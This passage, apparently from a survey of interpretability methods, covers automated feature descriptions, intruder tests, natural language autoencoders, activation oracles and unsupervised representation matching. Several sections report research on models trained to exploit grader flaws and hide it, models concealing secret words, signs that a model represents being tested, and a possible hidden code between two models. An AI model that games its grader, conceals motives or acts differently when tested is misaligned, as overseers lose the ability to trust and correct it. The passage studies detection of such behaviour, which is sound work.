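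The random draw of test passages accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. Small differences in score between published SAEs may therefore come from the choice of passages. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change tested, which is hard to reconcile with its good agreement with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. A high score also doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned, since features of untrained networks can score well.

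### Names based on effects

The descriptions so far cover only what activates a feature. This can be a poor guide to what the feature does, as with the feature that responded to "primary" but made the model write "school". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives two methods for describing features by their effects.

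**Vocabulary projection** treats the feature's direction v as if it were the model's final activation and calculates which tokens it favours:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and W_U is the table of weights that turns a final activation into a score for each token. Calculating these scores requires no example texts. A language model then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description.

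**Token change** holds the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

They tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw texts that the model had written under the influence of three different features, and had to pick the set that fitted the description. Descriptions from top examples usually did better on the input test and output-based descriptions on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds generally worked best on both tests. The input test is lenient. The description "dogs" would pass it easily for our pets feature, because sentences about dogs activate that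 feature.

Input-based and output-based descriptions of a feature can complement each other. One feature was active mainly in passages about business competition, and strengthening it promoted words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, each supplied part of the meaning for 23%, the output-based one was more general for another 23%, and they had no clear connection for 13%.

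Output-based descriptions also help with features that have no top examples because they were never active in the text collection. Using these descriptions and the favoured tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts that activated 62% of such features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in another part of the network. The approach is less suited to features that are hard to put into words, such as a token's position in the text.

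### A formal language for descriptions

Ordinary language causes some of the trouble because it leaves the edges of a concept vague. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the explainer use a small formal language instead. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category such as colours. The explainer can put these in sequence, offer alternatives or restrict them to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that responds to a time followed by "p.m."

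On GPT-2 and Gemma 2, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones and more repeatable. Given different samples of the same feature's examples, the explainer produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary language. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because a short formula can be phrased in fewer ways.

Boggust and colleagues also gave descriptions of 12 features to 24 AI experts, who wrote three phrases that should activate each feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers then compared each feature's activation on the best phrase and on the near miss. The formal descriptions did at least as well as the other kind for nine of the 12 features. This comparison directly tests whether people know where a concept ends, which the label "dogs" misstates. But the study was small, and the researchers had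 chosen features with accurate descriptions of both kinds.

Formal descriptions can mislead too. One feature responded to the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but was described by the expression for the field "musician". A reader of that description would wrongly expect "guitarist" to activate the feature strongly.

### Names borrowed from captions

CLIP-Dissect names neurons in image networks without the hand-marked pixels that Network Dissection uses. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to rate how well each word in a long list fits each image in a collection. It then gives each neuron the word whose ratings best match the neuron's activations. A later method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and can use a similar model called SigLIP.

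*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared five naming methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Crowd workers marked which of 180 images per neuron contained the named concept, and the researchers estimated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations over the whole image collection. Linear Explanations did best, even when limited to one concept per neuron, but its correlation was only about 0.2. Two newer methods, in which large language models write the descriptions, did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to these methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes the names too specific.

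SigLIP had supplied the winning names and also helped choose the images and weigh the workers' answers, which could have favoured those names. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes an analysis that weighed the answers without SigLIP, and Linear Explanations still came first for both networks.

These methods need no new labels, but they still depend on what people have already labelled or described. CLIP learned to connect words with pictures from captions that people had written, so it will probably struggle with anything captions rarely mention, such as the exact angle of a mug. The methods are also limited by their word lists. Network Dissection scored badly on these classifiers, probably because its labelled concepts lacked the animal species that the neurons distinguish. Language models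 that describe text features similarly depend on their training text, and may overlook a pattern that nobody has written about.

### Picking the intruder

Researchers can also test whether a feature makes sense to people without naming it. The idea comes from work on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In 2009, Chang and colleagues showed people words from one such group along with a word that did not belong, and asked them to find the intruder. The intruder should be easy to find if the group has a clear theme.

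Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to SAE features. The test-taker sees five passages with some words highlighted, four that activate a feature with similar strength and one that does not activate it, and has to pick the one that does not. Guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, or 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

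Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although it tended to find them less interpretable. This agreement makes it possible to run the test on many more features. The human figures come from people who knew the field and had designed the test, so outsiders might do worse.

In a variant, all five passages activated the feature, but one, the intruder, activated it more or less strongly than the others. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four passages from the strongest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations therefore often differ in recognisable ways, as with a feature that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to other pets.

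The standard intruder test can miss the difference between a narrow concept and a broader one, because it mixes passages that activate the feature with similar strength and one unrelated passage. If four passages are about dogs and the fifth is about tax law, the fifth is easy to pick out whether the feature stands for dogs, pets or animals. The test shows that the examples have something in common, but someone still has to find out how broad the concept is.

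*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Of 141 features, 61 scored better than chance at the 5% significance level. The paper sets a stricter standard for calling a feature interpretable, an accuracy of at least 50%.

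## Can a model describe its own activations in words?

A label such as "pets" describes one feature across many inputs. To understand a single activation, a reader still has to look up every feature active in it, often dozens, and work out what they mean together. Language models can write about almost any subject, so several groups have trained them to take an activation as input and describe it directly. These descriptions are hard to check because nobody has a correct one to compare them with.

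In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to check a model's description of an activation without a correct description to compare it with. A second model turns the description back into an activation, and the researchers measure how close the result is to the original. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses a few sentences of English in place of an ordinary autoencoder's short code.

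### From activation to text and back

An NLA describes the activations of one language model, the target, at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. It works as follows:

1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers take its activation at one token, rescaled to length one. Call this h.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with h inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
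3. The reconstructor, another copy of the target, cut off after the chosen layer, reads only this description. A learned linear map and a shift turn its final activation into an estimate ĥ of the original.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual summary is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean has an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

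The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser requires reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words, which do not change gradually as its weights change. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

### What keeps the text readable

Nothing in this loss requires the text to make sense, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried starting from plain copies of the target. A plain copy has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some of these early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

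They therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the list. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from straying too far from the word choices it had learned in the warm start. The English stays readable because of the warm start and this penalty, since the reconstruction loss doesn't reward readability.

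Claude had only the text, not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what the target model computes. The method is unsupervised in that nobody labelled any activations, but the descriptions get their form and much of their vocabulary from Claude's guesses.

The two models might still hide a code inside ordinary-looking sentences. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly after each change, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

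### Activation oracles

Activation oracles, introduced a few months earlier, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as the tone the assistant should adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, taken from seven labelled collections. In the third kind, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activation, which requires no labels beyond the text itself. Adding these examples generally improved the results, even on unrelated tasks.

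The hardest tests involved information that did not appear in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 versions of the model Gemma 2 9B to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles correctly named the person's favourite food, sport or other attribute about 14% of the time for open models and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles gave answers even when they were wrong, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

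A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether an activation represents the user as Russian, an oracle may answer yes because that is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percentage points. An NLA isn't given a question, so its description can include things nobody thought to ask about, but it may leave out what the researcher wants to know.

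*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An automated investigator read each method's output and tried to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, its reports scored 3.18 on average with an oracle and 2.67 with an NLA. Both scores were higher than that of an investigator that could only question the models (1.80), but a simpler method that requires no training scored 3.55. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with a text's genre and format and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing, so the investigator tended to miss it.

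### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could tell what an activation ought to contain. Scores rose during reinforcement learning in all five, though sometimes only slightly. In the classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already provided nearly all the accuracy. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing NLAs but do not show that an NLA is needed.

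Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide more demanding evidence in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They paired similar texts that differ in one important respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate model then answered a question about one of the texts, such as who lent the book, using the description of either that text or the other one. A description that only mentions lending and a book would not help. The advantage of having the right description roughly doubled in the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, so the descriptions became more specific to their own text.

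### Is the verbaliser just rewriting the input?

A verbaliser could do well on such tests by guessing what text the target model was reading and describing that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the usual objection to methods that put activations into words. The paper applied existing NLAs to 12 models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The models never say the word, but they do give hints, and a good guesser might work it out from those.

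Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoided this problem. They gave the same neutral text to a fine-tuned model and to the original, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, some descriptions contained the secret word. The most informative positions came before the user's message. The text up to that point was only formatting and a generic instruction to be helpful, so the word must have come from the change in the activations. "Book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" are exceptions, because the NLAs often produced those words whatever the secret word was.

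Another experiment took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description of the result mentioned "queen". Over about 30,000 such combinations and four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. The third word alone sometimes brings up the expected word, as "woman" might bring up "queen", but in the cases where it never did, the rate was still 77% to 82%. The combined vector did not come from any text, so the verbaliser had no input text to rephrase. It may still have solved part of the analogy itself, since it is a full language model and can draw inferences from what it receives.

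### Replies in Russian and a hidden motive

The best case for NLAs is a discovery that researchers made without starting from a specific question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, for unknown reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions for five such conversations, each with a different reply language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began replying, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

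This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The NLA did not prove the explanation, but it led them to check the training data, which could have shown that they were wrong.

They also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the model that grades its answers, and to hide this. Its odd habits included adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained information about the supposed flaws. That doesn't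 matter much for an audit, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations contained.

The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network described individual habits but not the motive behind them. The motive appeared only with an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint.

### False claims

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the source text. In Lek and colleagues' study, one source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but supplied three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

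NLA descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for recurring themes and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

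With more training, the Claude NLAs made false claims at roughly the same rate, and the quality of their writing declined. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three smaller open models, false or unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. In the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims about the text were false or had no support in it.

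Zhang and Turner tested how much the truth of the text matters for reconstruction. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with a normal warm start and one with a warm start on deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. After reinforcement learning, their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. A judge rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7% for the NLA trained on false descriptions. The normal NLA had scored 21% after its warm start, so reinforcement learning made its descriptions less accurate.

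They also added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every warm-start description. It disappeared within 100 training steps. Descriptions have limited length, and a sentence that never changes provides no information about the activation. Training therefore removes useless text, but it can keep false text that helps the reconstructor.

False text can still produce a good reconstruction, partly because the reconstructor relies heavily on the most recent words. Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the passage about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for another model, Qwen3-8B, that received the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached 0.64. An FVE between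 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a description gives any insight into what the model is doing.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust the reconstruction score. The score measures how close the reconstructed vector is to the original, not whether the explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that identifies an activation as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then explains it as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the identification, deleting the explanation doesn't change the score. Replacing it with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector.

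Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured the increase in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. This seems to suggest that a claim's truth matters, but Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect the same order if only closeness to the text mattered. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's processing.

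The best reply comes from two experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the change to steer the model. In the first, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions, subtracted one result from the other and steered the model with the difference at the line break. About half the time, the second line ended with "mouse" or "house", as intended. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

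This shows that the edited words correspond to something that can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model was planning to write "rabbit", because a vector built from "mouse" and "house" might promote those words regardless of what the original activation represented.

The second experiment doesn't have that weakness. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit changed only whether even numbers were rewarded or penalised, so it did not simply promote a word in the answer. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not appear in the public version of the model.

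Šekrst and Geld accept that editing the words changed the activation and that the model responded, but they argue that adding the difference vector may have been like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. On that reading, the activation carries information about the reward and affects the choice, but it need not be a belief. Their objection to the word "belief" is fair, but the edit still supports a modest explanation of what the activation does, which goes further than identifying it.

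However, that support comes from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. The objection to the score therefore holds, but it doesn't show that claims about processing are usually false, and nobody knows how often they are true. Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely checking such claims in much the same way. A researcher would edit one claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives no support for the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as it should if the claim is true.

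The objection matters most where independent checks are hardest to find. For example, researchers use NLAs to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested when it does not say so. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became rarer or stayed about as common when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. Something in the activations evidently tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld note that a representation of "artificial-looking prompt" would produce the same pattern as "I am being tested".

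### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues argue that the reconstruction loss also overlooks some true and useful information. A description usually fits many activations, and the reconstructor has to give one answer. If μ is the mean of the activations that fit, the best guess of length one has an expected squared error of

2 − 2‖μ‖

so the description affects the error only through the length of this mean. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right cancel out, as all four directions do together, so the mean is zero and the expected error is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser gets no credit for a correct and informative word.

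Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, but noise has moved the copy to about halfway between right and up. The reconstructor can then use the word "horizontal" to infer that the original pointed right. The reward adds up how much the description helps over a range of noise levels. In this example, the reward for the correct word is higher than for an uninformative one by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which corresponds to halving the number of possibilities.

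The table compares the two kinds of training. One language model tried to answer questions about each text using only its description. Other models checked the description's claims against the text and counted faults in the writing.

| Model and training | Questions answered correctly | False or unsupported claims | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
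| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B, standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as useful as before and contained fewer errors, but most of their claims were still false or unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't measure whether a claim is true either, so unsupported wording can still be rewarded if it helps predict the activation.

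### More layers, a reward for facts and the cost of long training

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing changed both what the verbaliser receives and what it is rewarded for. Their version for Qwen3-8B takes activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted summary of activations at earlier positions. This helps because information can be in different layers. For example, on several models with a secret word, the standard NLA revealed the word more often when it received an activation from an earlier layer than the one it had been trained on.

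They also rewarded true claims directly. A language model compared each description with the source text and with likely continuations, and the score it gave became part of the reward. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague and hedged. They therefore used it only for the last 50 steps, after 500 steps without it. The descriptions then became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

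This fix brings in outside knowledge, since the judge has to read the text. It also doesn't solve Šekrst and Geld's problem, because under its instructions the judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state.

To test whether the descriptions are useful, Bazzani and Mossing chose facts that the target model might use but does not report well, such as an essay writer's native language or when a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed these more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text. So the NLA brought out information the model had but could not readily state. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the advantage depends on which model is studied.

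Scores on all of their tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. But they got worse at indicating when a book was written and which method the model had used to solve a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information most useful for reconstruction can crowd out what an investigator wants to know. Scores for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer hardly changed after the first 100 steps, perhaps because the activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

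## Can meaning be carried over by matching two representations?

All the naming methods so far need a person or a model to describe inputs, outputs or activations. Another approach uses only the distances within each representation. If a model of images and a model of words arrange the same concepts in the same way, matching their patterns of distances may show which cluster of images goes with which word. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, this approach doesn't rely on captioned images.

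### Cats, dogs and planes

Suppose a language model places "cat" and "dog" 2 units apart, "dog" and "plane" 4 units apart, and "cat" and "plane" 5 units apart. A separate image model groups photographs into three unnamed clusters, with A 2 units from B, B 4 units from C, and A 5 units from C. For each of the six ways to assign the words to the clusters, the table gives the sum of the squared differences between the cluster distances and the corresponding word distances.

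| A | B | C | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | plane | 0 |
| dog | cat | plane | 2 |
| plane | dog | cat | 8 |
| dog | plane | cat | 14 |
| plane | cat | dog | 14 |
| cat | plane | dog | 18 |

Only one assignment fits exactly, so the three clusters get their names without anyone looking at a photograph.

If "plane" is instead 5 units from both animals, and C is 5 units from both A and B, then swapping "cat" and "dog" changes none of the distances, so two assignments have a mismatch of 0. This is a leftover symmetry like those of the turntable, and one labelled photograph of a cat would remove it.

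In practice the distances never agree exactly, so a method has to pick the assignment with the smallest mismatch, which may be wrong. Suppose the original word distances stay the same, but the image model places C 4.6 from the dogs in B and 4.4 from the cats in A. The correct assignment now has a mismatch of 0.72, while the one that swaps cats and dogs has only 0.32. A better search can't fix this, because the wrong assignment has the smallest mismatch.

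### Translation without a dictionary

Researchers first used this idea to translate words. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) recounts that a single linear map connects word vectors from models trained separately on two languages. A rotation is enough, and researchers can find it without translated pairs. This later made it possible to translate whole sentences without parallel texts.

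Some of these methods compare distances, as in the cat example. Others train a map until a second network can't distinguish the mapped words from real words of the other language. Wasserstein Procrustes, which later work on images also uses, alternates between pairing the words that are closest under the current rotation and finding the best rotation for those pairs. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that such searches can fail even when a good linear map exists. For speech and text, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes matching without pairs as less accurate than matching with them, but still robust.

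### Naming classes of images

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether distances alone can connect images with words. They averaged the image vectors for each class, and did the same for several short texts about each class. Let X(i, j) be the distance between image classes i and j, and Y(k, l) the distance between names k and l. The task is to find the assignment π of names to classes that minimises a total such as

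Σ (X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)))²

over all pairs of classes. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. The cost of calling a class "cat" depends on which class is called "dog", so one can't price each choice separately. If one could, the problem would be a linear assignment problem, for which fast exact methods exist. Ten classes already allow 3,628,800 assignments, and 100 classes allow about 10¹⁵⁸.

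Their solver extends an older method by Hahn and Grant. It solves a long series of linear problems, each of which moves part of the pairwise objective into a constant. No assignment can have an objective value below this constant. The solver also evaluates every assignment it finds and keeps the one with the lowest value. If that value equals the constant, the assignment is provably the best. The solver found provably best assignments for problems with up to 40 classes, but its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so doubling the number makes it take about 32 times as long.

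Finding the best assignment matters a lot. In one test with ten classes, the best assignment had an objective value of 0.32 (lower is better) and named every class correctly. A faster approximate method averaged 0.55, much better than the 1.81 of random assignments, but it named only 38% of the classes correctly.

The best results with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or captions, were 80% correct on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10. Both datasets contain small photographs in the same ten categories, but the photographs differ. Most of the 32 image models did better than the 10% expected by chance. For problems this small, Schnaus and colleagues could find the best assignment with certainty, so the errors on CIFAR-10 come from the distances, not the search.

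These tests used some labels, because people had already sorted the images into classes and only the names were missing. Tests with more than ten classes depended on labels even more, because the researchers used the true pairing to search two 100-class collections for the subsets whose image and word distances agreed best. Accuracy fell as the subsets grew, and accurate matches were mostly limited to subsets of fewer than 40 classes. This shows that some sets of concepts have matching arrangements, but a person without the pairing would not know which ones.

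In their last experiment, Schnaus and colleagues did not sort the CIFAR-10 images in advance. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the images into ten groups, matched the group centres to the ten names, and gave every image its group's name. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the images correctly, compared with 10% by chance. The other five combinations scored between 27% and 45%. The method still needs a list of the right names, and it can't match a concept that exists in only one of the two representations. The researchers' example is "freedom of speech", which has no obvious place among photographs.

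### Translating between text models

Two text models should be easier to match. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's vector for a text into the vector another model would compute for the same text. It trains on a million texts for each model, and the two sets have no texts in common.

A vector x passes through an input network for its own model, a network shared by both models, and an output network for the other model. Call the whole translation F₁, and the translation in the opposite direction F₂. Training combines several losses:

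- **Adversarial:** as in a GAN, a second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. Another such network does the same inside the shared part.
- **Cycle:** translating there and back should return the original vector, so training reduces ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- **Distance-preserving:** two texts should be as similar after translation as before.
- **Reconstruction:** a vector that passes through the shared network and returns to its own model should not change.

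With only the first two losses, a translator could turn every text about sport into one about cooking and back again, as long as the results looked like real vectors. The distance-preserving loss penalizes such exchanges. When Jha and colleagues removed either this loss or the cycle loss for one pair of models, the translations were close to useless. But as with the discs, the method could not detect a rotation of a perfectly round cloud, so it needs a cloud with some irregular structure.

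The translators were tested on held-out questions and Wikipedia text, with 8,192 candidates for each translated vector. Five text models give 20 combinations of source and target. In six of these, the vectors already match almost perfectly without translation. For the other 14, the nearest candidate was the right one 82% to 100% of the time with translation, and almost never without it.

The same translators did worse on medical records, which contain many terms that are rare in the training text. For the 14 difficult combinations, the nearest of 8,192 records was the right one 1% to 60% of the time, and less than 25% of the time for ten of them. Chance would be about 0.01%. On tweets, with only 800 candidates, the range was 53% to 100%. Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. For one combination, it fell only from 92% to 81% with 50,000 vectors from the source model instead of a million,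 but it was 1% with 10,000.

Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs because adversarial training is unstable. Somebody without known pairs can't easily tell which run is best, so the average run is a fairer test. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) measured average performance for ten pairs of text models. Its ranking error is the share of candidates that rank above the right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average error was 0.41 for vec2vec and 0.0003 for *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), a simpler method that fits a linear map in stages. Text models therefore do share an arrangement that is easy to exploit, and vec2vec does poorly because of how it is trained.

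### Do representations converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect matching arrangements. Under this hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable, even across images and text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the way researchers measure similarity. A common measure, CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. Its score for two unrelated representations grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer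 of the other and report the highest score, which raises the scores of deeper models.

Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model many times and repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. If only 5% of shuffled scores exceed τ, and the highest possible score is 1, a real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and 1,024 images with texts. The correlation between CKA and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A local measure, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, kept its correlation of about 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

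*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes both the scale and the use of exact values. The local measure depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on exact values. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts how many links the two sets share. This measure also rose with model size after the correction. When the distances also had to agree, the rise faded at both the local and the global scale. The global measure is partly local, though, because the shortest set of links always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up more than half of the set. The evidence for global agreement is therefore weaker than the evidence that exact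 distances agree poorly.

Neighbourhoods do not match closely either. Balestriero and LeCun measured how far nearest neighbours overlap between DINOv2 and language models on the same kind of test. Even for Qwen2.5-72B, only about 15% of the ten nearest neighbours were the same, compared with about 1% by chance. So we should not expect a matching method to find the exact caption for an image, and the method should rely on which things are close rather than on precise distances.

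*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) applies the second point by replacing each similarity with its rank among all the similarities in the same model. It then solves the same assignment problem with the same solver. This raised the share of correctly named classes from 15% to 79% on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The image model was CLIP, which had learned from captions, and people had again sorted the images into classes. When the researchers put 40% of the images into wrong classes, accuracy fell by about an eighth on CIFAR-100 but by 44% on another 100-class collection.

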